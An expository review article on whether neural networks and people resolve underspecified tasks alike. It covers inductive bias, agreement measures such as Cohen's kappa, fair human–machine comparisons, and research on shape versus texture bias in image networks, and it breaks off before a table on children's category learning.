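# Whether neural networks generalize like humans on underspecified tasks

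## Tasks that leave the answer open, and what inductive bias decides

A task is underspecified when its examples or instructions fit two or more rules that give different answers on new cases. Psychologists have long used such tasks to find out what people assume when the evidence doesn't settle the answer. Machine-learning researchers now give them to neural networks to see whether they generalize as people do.

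In an example from *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022), a learner sees green diamonds and purple circles, which a teacher calls by the invented names "dax" and "fep" respectively. The learner then sees a green circle, which is a dax if colour determines the name and a fep if shape does. Both rules fit all the earlier examples, and more green diamonds and purple circles wouldn't distinguish them, because both rules give those objects the same names. The green circle is a disambiguating item, meaning a test case on which the competing rules give different answers, so the learner's choice shows which rule it learned.

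More than two rules fit the examples. Another is "A dax is both green and diamond-shaped, and everything else is a fep." Experimenters usually compare two rules because two are easy to score, but the number of rules that fit a real set of examples may be unlimited.

The intended rule is the one that the person who set the task had in mind. An unintended rule also fits the examples, but the task setter did not mean it. Dasgupta and colleagues built their example around colour, so colour is the intended rule there and shape is an unintended one. A learner that follows an unintended rule still gets the examples right. If an image classifier recognises a class of objects by a watermark in the corner of the training pictures, its accuracy on those pictures will not show that it relies on the watermark.

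### Unclear tasks and unclear inputs

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an unclear task from an unclear input. In "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task is clear (find the person that "her" refers to), but the sentence does not contain the answer, and a hundred solved pronoun puzzles would not supply it. In the green circle example, the object is in full view but the task is unclear, and one well-chosen extra example, such as a purple diamond with its name, would clarify it.

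The distinction is less clear with spoken instructions. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen commands for robots, includes the command "Put the cup on the kitchen table" in a room with several cups. Several actions satisfy the command, but the speaker may have wanted only one of them. Because the robot takes its task from the command, the task is unclear too. If the speaker had just asked for the ceramic cup, the meaning would be clear, so the dataset leaves out earlier conversation of this sort to keep the command ambiguous.

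The question matters in practice because instructions and training examples never cover every case. Tamkin and colleagues argue that in complex work such as programming, even a thoughtful specification will probably miss some features that matter. Two recent benchmarks for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step jobs with software tools) create such gaps on purpose. *LHAW* (2026) removes a detail from a long task so that an agent could assume a wrong value and fail. *AM-Bench* (2026) starts from a complete request and blurs or deletes its goal, context or constraints. An agent can sometimes ask what the user meant, but only about gaps it has noticed, and a user who had to spell out every detail would save little effort by delegating. So people rely on the system to fill most gaps as they would have. Confidence that trained systems will extend human intentions sensibly to new situations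 depends at least partly on the same expectation.

### What decides when the examples do not

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit its data equally well. *Comparative Experiments on Disambiguating Word Senses* quotes the standard definition, given by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1980: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples. Every learner needs some bias to generalize from finite examples to an unlimited range of possible cases, so the term is not a criticism. Griffiths (2024) explains in *Bayesian Models of Cognition* that people's bias may be knowledge from other experiences, a general preference for simpler hypotheses, or an innate limit on which hypotheses they consider at all.

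Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows exactly where this preference enters. For two hypotheses it has a convenient form in terms of odds, which Griffiths and Yuille (2011), in *Technical Introduction*, set out. Applied to the colour and shape rules it reads:

P(shape | examples) / P(colour | examples) = [P(examples | shape) / P(examples | colour)] × [P(shape) / P(colour)]

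The bar means "given". The left side gives the odds after learning. The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two rules predict the examples. The second is the prior odds, which measure how much the learner favoured one rule over the other before seeing the examples.

The likelihood ratio usually affects the posterior odds more than the prior odds do. Griffiths and Yuille imagine a box with two coins, one that lands heads half the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking, so the prior odds are even, and flips it ten times. Ten heads in a row give odds of about 357 to 1 for the biased coin, while five heads and five tails give about 165 to 1 for the fair one. Either result would outweigh a mild initial preference for the other coin.

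The dax examples do not have this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a learner initially favours shape by 3 to 1 and allows for the teacher using the wrong name 5% of the time. Each green diamond called "dax" then has probability 0.95 under both the colour rule and the shape rule. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 however many such examples the learner sees.

| Examples seen | Likelihood ratio (shape : colour) | Odds after learning |
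| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 3 to 1 for shape |
| One green diamond, one purple circle | 1 | 3 to 1 for shape |
| 500 of each | 1 | 3 to 1 for shape |
| 500 of each, plus one purple diamond called "fep" | 1/19 | about 6 to 1 for colour |
| 500 of each, plus two purple diamonds called "fep" | 1/361 | about 120 to 1 for colour |

A thousand examples leave the learner's preference unchanged, but a single purple diamond reverses it. The number of examples matters much less than whether any of them distinguishes between the rules. The third row also shows why underspecified tasks are useful for measuring priors. Griffiths notes that researchers can use Bayes' rule to infer people's priors from the hypotheses they select. When the likelihood ratio is 1, the choice reflects the prior alone.

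None of this requires a person or a network to calculate Bayes' rule. Griffiths treats the rule as a description of the problem and its ideal solution, and leaves open what mechanism produces the behaviour. No line in a network's code sets odds of 3 to 1 for shape, but if the network behaves as though one did, that tendency is its inductive bias.

### Where a network's bias comes from

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text coded as numbers, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic units. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. To train the network, a program runs it on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The rule the network has learned is whatever the final weights compute, and nobody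 programs in a rule based on colour or shape.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) traces a network's inductive bias to its architecture (how its units connect), its training algorithm and its training data. Because training data is one of the sources, what a learner picks up from earlier examples can become part of the bias it brings to later ones. In a 2002 study, Smith and colleagues taught toddlers names for objects grouped by shape, and the children then applied new names to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) adapted those lessons for small networks, varying the number of categories and the number of examples per category.

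This is especially true of language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining is their first and longest round of training, on a huge and varied collection of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the weights. The set can be as small as the 272 examples on which Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned a large model. Developers also train many models on human feedback, meaning answers that people have written or rated. In-context learning doesn't change the weights. The user puts a few examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model picks up the pattern from them.

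A network can be given the dax problem in several ways, which may produce different answers. When an untrained network learns only from pictures of green diamonds and purple circles, the pictures leave the answer open, so its architecture and training algorithm determine it. A language model that reads descriptions of the same objects in a prompt also draws on what it learned in pretraining, which may well include how people tend to name things. A finding about one of these networks is therefore weak evidence about the other.

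### What "human-like" can mean

Suppose 70 people out of 100 call the green circle a fep. A network could resemble them by having the same modal choice, the answer that a group of people or repeated runs of a model give most often. It could also have the same spread of choices, answering "fep" about 70 times in 100, or choose "fep" for the same reason, because the object is round. Researchers have called all of these "human-like", but matching people in one way does not guarantee matching them in the others.

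In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to complete word analogies that people had completed in an earlier study. On average, the most frequent answer made up 64% of human responses and 85% of the models' responses. Part of that gap comes from a sampling setting that cut off some of the open models' rarer answers. Raters judged four models' most frequent answers about as good as the most frequent human answers, and the other two models' slightly worse. These ratings compare quality, so they don't show whether the models and people gave the same answers.

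*The One-Word Census* (2026) compares the words that models and people choose. It asked 105 language models for one-word answers to prompts such as "a fruit". These prompts contain no examples to learn from, but they leave the answer just as open. The models' answers varied less than people's. With one vote per model, the most common answer took 75% of the vote on average across 14 categories, compared with 34% among people. Models and people shared the same most common answer in only 5 of the 14 categories, although 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one person had also given.

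Spread is also hard to compare because running one model many times is not like polling many people. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and draws from them, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1.0, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) used that setting to study how people and a model interpret words such as "only" and "even". The model reproduced the human pattern of ratings, but its answers barely varied from run to run. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated runs showed between 10% and 72% of the variability found among people, depending on the model. A 70–30 split among people may come from individuals who would each give the same answer again, or from individuals who are each unsure. Griffiths reports that people tend to match probabilities,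 choosing an answer about as often as they believe it to be right, so some of the spread probably lies within individuals.

The reason for a choice is the hardest of these to observe. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, studied puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In one puzzle the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle, and a human participant wrote roughly that. The language model Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as numbers, gave a different rule, which was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations and produced the correct grid. Over 480 puzzles, about 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's model o3 came with an unintended or wrong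 rule, against about 7% of people's correct grids. The comparison is imperfect because the people saw pictures and roughly 19% of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. A stated rule is also only indirect evidence of what a model did, though in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the grid followed from the stated rule. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) likewise holds that matching human accuracy is not enough for a system to count as thinking like a person. The practical worry is that two solvers who reach the same answer by different rules will disagree on some later case.

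Being human-like is also separate from being correct. Dasgupta and colleagues did not measure how people answer, but they expect people to call the green circle a fep, because earlier research found that people extend names by shape. Their intended rule was colour, so if they are right about people, the typical human answer is wrong. Tamkin and colleagues found a case where a human preference happened to match the intended answer. They gave people two labelled sentences and hid which feature decided the label, so that guessing would score about 50%. When the hidden feature was negation ("may" against "may not"), people scored 100%, perhaps because negation stands out to them. The same preference would have given wrong answers if the task setter had meant the other feature in those sentences. When participants and models worked through 20 labelled examples, with the right answer revealed after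 each, the best language model identified the intended feature more reliably than people did, and was to that extent less like them.

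## How to test whether people and a network resolve an ambiguity alike

One green circle shows how one learner resolved one ambiguity on one occasion. Comparing people with a network takes many disambiguating items, and a way of scoring the answers that can tell a preference from a guess. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, worked out most of the procedure for language models. In one of their tasks, every review with the label 1 praised a film and every review with the label 0 criticised a restaurant, so the label could depend on sentiment or on topic. The steps, in order, are:

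1. Choose two rules that a learner might plausibly follow, each of which gives one of two answers. Si and colleagues paired the label that a dataset normally carries, such as sentiment, with an alternative such as topic, length or the final punctuation mark.
2. Build training examples on which the rules agree. Si and colleagues put 16 in each prompt, eight for each label.
3. Build disambiguating items on which the rules differ, such as a glowing review of a restaurant. Si and colleagues used 1,200, and each rule gave the answer 1 on half of them.
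4. Balance the labels and shuffle the order. Language models tend to favour the commonest label in the prompt, or the most recent one, and in an unbalanced set either habit could look like a preference for a rule.
5. Give the same examples and items to people and to the network, with labels (such as 0 and 1) that don't hint at either rule.
6. Score the answers.

Human participants tire, so if they all see the items in the same order, their late mistakes fall on the same items and look like agreement. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore recommend a different random order for each participant.

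### Accuracy on a rule

The simplest score is accuracy on a rule, which Si and colleagues call h-accuracy. For a rule h,

accuracy on h = (disambiguating items on which the learner's answer equals h's answer) / (all disambiguating items)

The score only measures how closely the learner's answers follow h. Calling it "accuracy" is slightly misleading, because neither rule is the correct one.

When there are only two possible answers, the scores for the two rules sum to one, because the rules disagree on every disambiguating item and the learner must match exactly one of them. A learner that matches the shape rule on 840 of 1,200 items matches the colour rule on the other 360, which gives scores of 0.70 and 0.30. With more than two possible answers, the scores can sum to less than one. Geirhos and colleagues let people and networks choose among 16 categories, so someone who sees a cat's outline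 filled with elephant skin could answer "car", which matches neither the shape nor the texture.

A score of 0.5 means that the learner favoured neither rule overall. It doesn't mean that the learner was guessing. Take a test in which half of the items are green circles and half are purple diamonds:

| | Colour rule | Shape rule | "Green and diamond-shaped" rule | Always "dax" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
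| Answer to a green circle | dax | fep | fep | dax |
| Answer to a purple diamond | fep | dax | fep | dax |
| Accuracy on colour | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy on shape | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A learner that says "dax" to everything correctly scores 0.5, but only because the items are balanced. If 900 of the 1,200 items were purple diamonds, the same learner would score 0.75 for shape without using shape. A learner that follows the conjunctive rule (a dax is both green and diamond-shaped) also scores 0.5, even though it applies a definite rule every time. Reporting the two kinds of item separately would distinguish both learners from a guesser, because each gives the same answer to every item of a kind, while a guesser's answers vary.

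Chance and the choice of examples both affect the score slightly. Someone who guessed at random on each of 1,200 items would score between about 0.47 and 0.53 in 95% of tests. A different set of 16 examples can shift a language model's preference, so Si and colleagues averaged over three sets and reported how much the score varied across sets.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two learners can both score 0.80 for shape and still disagree often, because they may choose by colour on different items. Geirhos and colleagues devised a measure called error consistency for this situation. They recorded whether each learner classified each picture correctly, counted how often two learners were both right or both wrong, and corrected for the matches expected by chance. An underspecified task has no correct answer, but the same calculation works with "picked shape" in place of "was correct".

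If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of items on which the two learners pick shape, then

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In chance agreement, the first term covers items where both learners pick shape, and the second covers items where both pick colour. The second formula is Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists and doctors have long used to compare raters. It is 1 when the learners agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as independent learners would, and negative when they agree less often than that.

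Suppose each learner picks shape 80% of the time. Out of 100 items, we would expect both to pick shape on 64 and both to pick colour on 4 by chance, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.06. In that case, both pick shape on 65 items and both pick colour on 5, one more of each than expected by chance.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when two learners pick shape equally often, κ equals the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce their agreement. For example, if one learner copied 6% of its answers, κ would be 0.06.

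These two learners are alike in strongly preferring shape, but their κ is low because the formula subtracts all the agreement that preference produces and leaves only agreement about the exceptions. Calculating κ on the names themselves would give a very different result. If the items are balanced and each learner says "dax" half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 70% gives a κ of 0.40. Both calculations are legitimate, but the one on names counts the shared preference as agreement. Researchers have to report which one they used, and should report accuracy on each rule beside it.

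| Learner A picks shape | Learner B picks shape | Chance agreement | Observed agreement | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 70% | 0.06 |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 90% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 90% | 66% | 80% (the most possible) | 0.41 |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 70% (the only possibility) | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | undefined |

If people pick shape 70% of the time and the network always picks it, a comparison of modal choices would miss the difference, because the modal choice is shape for both. κ doesn't measure the difference either. A network that always picks shape agrees with a person on exactly the items where the person picks shape, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so κ would be 0 whether the person picked shape 95% of the time or 5%. The 30-point gap between the shares is the informative number.

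A less extreme mismatch, such as 70% against 90%, caps κ without forcing it to 0. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items on which people's responses divide evenly, because κ then equals the share of copied answers whatever the network's own rate. In an underspecified task, those would be items on which people pick each rule about half the time. This would exclude items on which people strongly prefer one rule, and those preferences are the most interesting.

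Sometimes a network's 100/0 split comes from the experimenter's settings. Si and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, so a model that assigns 51% to shape on every item gives the same 100/0 result as one that assigns 99%. It is better to compare the model's probabilities with the shares of people who choose each answer. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, did something close to this with 142 people and 46 language models, who chose between two ways of completing short everyday scenarios. For the model that fitted people best, they compared people's accuracy with the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong completions. The correlation was 0.89 across the averages for different types of scenario, but the match was only moderate for individual scenarios within a type.

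κ is also noisy. Two extra matches in 100 could easily be luck. Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for κ still spans about 0.2 with 400 items, and they advise at least 1,000 per learner. When they reanalysed an earlier comparison of people with 52 image networks, the gap between people and networks held up, but no network's interval was clear of its neighbours'. A claim that one network is more human-like than another therefore needs much more data than a claim that both differ from people.

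### Agreement between people as the ceiling

A network's κ with people should be compared with the κ between two people rather than with 1, because people also disagree with one another. Geirhos and colleagues had ten people and a range of image networks classify 1,280 cue-conflict images, in which the shape comes from one object and the surface texture from another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that the network reached about a fifth of the agreement between people. Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, uses the same division for its behavioural scores, as Klein and colleagues describe.

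These networks date from 2020 or earlier. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer test of image models, found values between 0.15 and 0.45. Those values should not be compared with the ceiling of 0.331, because agreement between people probably changes with the pictures, so each set of pictures needs its own ceiling.

The ceiling is below 1 partly because people don't always agree with themselves, so a network can hardly be expected to predict their answers perfectly. Studdiford and Lupyan asked a second group of 70 participants some questions twice, and accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60.

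The ceiling works only if agreement is corrected for chance. If each person picks shape on 70% of items, independently of everyone else, two people agree on 58% of items. A network that always picks shape agrees with a person on 70% of them, so on raw agreement it looks more human than another person does. The network scores higher because it always makes the same choice, which people don't do.

Even a κ at the ceiling wouldn't prove that a network reaches its answers the way people do. Geirhos and colleagues call high consistency necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort by different methods but always produce the same list.

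### What spoils a comparison

The most common flaw in these comparisons is probably that people receive more help than the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while the models get only the test question. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a case where this changed the conclusion. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received training and feedback on the task. When Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

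Underspecified tasks make this harder to fix. A practice trial with feedback can reveal the rule, so the practice has to be as ambiguous as the test or use unrelated materials. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) cite evidence that small changes in instructions or presentation alter which features people think a task is about. In an ordinary test that would be a nuisance, but here the choice of features is what the experiment measures.

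A second mismatch arises when people see pictures and the model reads text, as in the grid puzzles of Beger and colleagues. Someone who looks at a green circle has to pick out its colour and shape, whereas a language model that reads "a green circle" is given both features, with the shape as the noun. This wording might push the model towards shape, but we can't tell from a comparison in which only the people had pictures. Even when people and a network are shown the same picture, their inputs differ somewhat. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that human vision is sharp and colourful only near the centre of gaze, whereas a network may receive an image that is equally sharp everywhere.

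Prior familiarity is trickier, because past experience is a legitimate source of inductive bias. But if a model's training text described the experiment and its result, the model may only be reproducing that result. Psychologists invent objects and words like "dax" to rule out such memory, but "dax" now appears in so many papers that a language model's training text probably includes it. Thalmann and Schulz propose that researchers clearly define the ability they are measuring, use tasks from several domains, and choose tasks that are new to both people and machines. Novelty is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet.

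Testing a single model also doesn't show how other models would choose. Si and colleagues' error bars, for example, show only how one model's score varied over three sets of examples. Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because they tend to resemble one another. Geirhos and colleagues measured a κ of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with a different, brain-inspired design. That is more than twice the figure for two people, so ten such networks would provide far less independent information than ten people.

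The last mistake is to treat a network's score against the designers' answers as a measure of how human-like it is. Studdiford and Lupyan's participants gave the designers' answers only 71% of the time. In one item, the soup is on the table and someone turns on the stove. The designers' answer is that the soup gets colder, but many people get this wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, yet both predicted people's answers less well than gemma-4-12b, a much weaker model that scored 61%.

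Scoring against the answer key also overstates human ability if the researcher assumes that people would get everything right instead of testing them on the task. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for this habit of judging other minds against an exaggerated view of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which researchers excuse people's mistakes as lapses but treat a model's mistakes as proof that it lacks the ability.

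### Performance, competence and "species-fair" conditions

Firestone connects these faults to an old distinction in linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Infants drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to know that unsupported things fall, but their clumsiness hides this knowledge. Accounting for limits on performance can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't produce English sounds, so researchers taught sign language to one named Nim, but he still never learned to build sentences.

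Firestone sets out three conditions for what he calls a "species-fair" comparison, each with a case in which it changed a conclusion:

- **Limit machines like humans.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a network misname it while people see no difference. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool networks after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. The resulting changes were visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly made the same mistakes.
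- **Limit humans like machines.** Networks confidently give names such as "crossword puzzle" to patterns that look meaningless to people. But a network has to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each species.** People's recognition of a cropped picture collapses once the patch shrinks below a critical size, while networks seemed to decline gradually. Those patches came from tests on people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing the network, its accuracy dropped just as sharply.

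Some differences between people and networks remain after such scrutiny. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. Firestone found no limitation of eyesight, answer format or materials that would explain the gap.

The distinction between competence and performance needs some adjustment for underspecified tasks, since a preference for shape isn't an ability that a learner can have or lack. But how a question is asked can still hide a preference or create one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities that a model assigns to text as its competence, and its answers to direct questions as its performance. For the green circle, a researcher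 would compare the probabilities of "dax" and "fep" as the next word after "this is a", instead of asking which name is right and relying on the model to answer in the required format.

Which measurement matters depends on its purpose. Someone who delegates work to a model relies on its performance, so the relevant measurement is how it answers prompts that resemble real use. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, similarly hold that people and AI systems can work together effectively if the results of generalization match, even if the process does not. That seems right for tested cases but not for new ones, where people and models that follow different rules may give different answers.

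Firestone concedes that matching test conditions for people and networks is sometimes impossible or undesirable, and that perhaps no single test can meet all three of his criteria. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute which suggests that even identical materials don't guarantee a fair test. Lewis and Mitchell gave language models letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, and the models' scores fell. Webb and colleagues replied that these puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without tools. People have to keep track of positions too, but this may be much easier for them because they can look back at the alphabet in front of them. Removing the counting for the models would change the puzzle.

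Adapting the task to each learner also conflicts with measuring chance-corrected agreement (κ), which requires both learners to answer the same items. If people see pictures and a model reads descriptions, a researcher can defend comparing how often each picks shape. But κ is much harder to interpret, because it is unclear whether a picture and its description count as one item.

The opposite danger is that every observed difference prompts another accommodation, so nothing ever counts against a shared preference. Firestone answers this with a standard from developmental psychology, where anyone who claims a deep difference between infants and adults must either remove the suspected constraint experimentally or argue that it makes no relevant difference. For the green circle, that would mean testing with pictures and with words, with "a green circle" and with "a circular green thing", and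 with both prompted answers and probabilities. If the model stops preferring shape when "circle" is no longer the noun, its preference was about wording, and the people who looked at pictures never faced the same choice.

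## Sorting pictures by shape, texture, size or pattern

Much of the evidence that people extend names by shape goes back to an experiment that psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones reported in 1988. As Yoshida and Smith describe it in *Known and Novel Noun Extensions*, an experimenter showed preschool children a roughly U-shaped wooden object and told them "This is a dax." The children then had to pick out the other daxes from objects that varied in shape, size and material. They gave the name to everything with the same shape, including objects made of metal mesh and objects a hundred times larger.

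A feature bias is a tendency to use one feature rather than another that predicts the label equally well. *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, by Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, reviews thirty years of research on one such bias, children's shape bias. They concede that the original experiment was too small by today's standards, but consider the effect robust because many later experiments found it. The number of words a child can say predicts the bias better than the child's age does.

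Children's shape bias also depends on what they hear. According to *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees*, young children don't show the same preference when the experimenter asks for a matching object without giving a name. Kucker and colleagues say that English-speaking children attend to material when the experimenter calls a non-solid substance "some dax". Yoshida and Smith gave ambiguous objects familiar names, calling the same object an "egg" or a "pickle". The children attended to shape when the name belonged to things that share a shape, such as eggs, but not when it belonged to things that share a colour or material.

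Smith argues that children expect a new noun to name things of similar shape because most of the nouns they learn early do. If she is right, the bias comes at least partly from the examples children learn from. Image networks also learn from named examples, so they might acquire the same bias.

### Shape against colour, then shape against texture

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on Inception, a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In one set of three pictures, the new object was a silver tuning fork, the shape match was a black tuning fork, and the colour match was a silver guitar capo (a clamp for the strings). The network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the researchers gave the new object the name of whichever match had the more similar list.

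Inception chose the shape match in 68% of sets of pictures showing objects from psychologists' experiments with children, and in 97% of sets that Ritter and colleagues collected from the web. The second figure may overstate the preference for shape, because objects matched by shape can have more in common than their outline, as a black tuning fork and a silver one do.

Ritter and colleagues also trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. On the psychologists' objects, the copies matched by shape 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost identical. So networks with the same design, the same training data and nearly the same accuracy can still differ in how often they match objects by shape.

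A year later, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made cue-conflict images by giving one picture the texture of another. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

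| | Chose shape | Chose texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

The people had practised with feedback, but only on ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree, so the practice didn't reveal which feature to use. Two further groups had specific instructions, one to go by shape and the other by texture. The median response took 827 milliseconds with the shape instructions and 828 with the neutral ones, but 942 with the texture instructions. This suggests that people go by shape unless told otherwise.

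The 95.9% may not hold for every kind of object. The 16 categories were things like cats, knives and bicycles, which people probably know mainly by shape. Given what Yoshida and Smith found with names like "pickle", a test with cheeses and pumpkins might give a lower figure.

The two results for networks are compatible, because Ritter and colleagues set shape against colour rather than texture. A network that relies most on texture, less on shape and least on colour would produce both results. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested recognised greyscale photographs as well as they recognised colour ones, so colour seems to be a weak cue for them.

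The difference in methods may also have contributed to the different results. Ritter and colleagues compared activations inside the network, while Geirhos and colleagues used its final answers. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a network's later layers contain more information about shape than its answers reflect.

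### Why the networks chose texture, and what changed it

Geirhos and colleagues tested a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top five predictions still included the correct category for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Rules based on texture and rules based on shape can therefore both fit the training pictures fairly well.

Geirhos and colleagues separated the rules by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left the shapes mostly intact but made texture useless for predicting the label. The small-patch network's accuracy fell to 10% when it was trained and tested on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose shape on 81% of the cue-conflict images, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs.

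Repainting the pictures is like showing the dax learner some purple diamonds called "fep". It shows that the network can learn the shape rule when the examples require it, but not which rule the network would learn if the examples fitted both rules equally well.

Hermann and colleagues came closer to testing that by measuring how easily networks learn each rule. They used Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter, and trained networks to name either the large letter (the shape) or the small one (the texture). AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned them from fewer examples. The design of these networks therefore doesn't seem to make shape especially hard to learn.

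Hermann and colleagues then found that a standard training step had favoured texture. Developers often train image networks on random crops, which can contain as little as 8% of a photograph. Such a crop may cut off most of a dog's outline while leaving plenty of fur. When ResNet-50 learned from central crops instead, its shape score rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. (The shape score is the share of shape choices among answers that match either shape or texture.)

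Other changes made texture less reliable, and their effects added up. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to ResNet-50's training | Shape score | Accuracy on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (random crops) | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distort the colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur the pictures | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Add visual noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Keep at least 64% of the picture in each crop | 48.7% | 73.5% |
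| Alter pictures with 75% probability instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Train for three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network was less accurate on ordinary photographs, but its accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Sketches have outlines and very little texture, so a network that uses shape classifies them more accurately. Whether the change was an improvement depends on which pictures the network is used to classify.

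Changing the networks themselves made less difference. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally relied less on texture, but networks that imitate the human visual system had about the same texture bias as ordinary ones. Networks built on self-attention, the central mechanism in most language models, did too. Training without category labels reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others.

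Hermann and colleagues conclude that people and these networks may classify images differently mainly because they have seen different data. Their experiments partly support this, since changing the pictures had by far the largest effect. But their best network reached only 62.2%, compared with the 95.9% that Geirhos and colleagues measured in people, so the changes tested account for only part of the gap.

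### Children and a network with the same lessons

Adults and ImageNet networks have had very different experience before a test. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, tried to make the comparison fairer by teaching children and a network the same invented categories from the same pictures, following Firestone's conditions for a species-fair test. They taught 24 children aged 5 to 7 and trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, 20 times from different random starts.

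Each child learned six categories with names such as "modi". Shape, size or pattern (dotted, striped or plain) decided whether an object belonged to a category. For each category, the child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each. In some pairs both objects were modis, and in the others only one was. The experimenter labelled one, three or all six of the pairs, saying either "These are both modis" or "Only this is a modi". For the rest, the experimenter said "Look at these!" The child then saw 12 new objects and had to say which were modis.

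The pairs also differed in alignment, or how easy they made it to spot the feature that mattered. When only one object was a modi, the objects in a well-aligned pair differed only in that feature, while those in a poorly aligned pair might differ in colour and shape as well as size. When both objects were modis, a poorly aligned pair also shared a colour, so a child could reasonably think that colour made them modis.

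The table gives the average proportion of correct answers.

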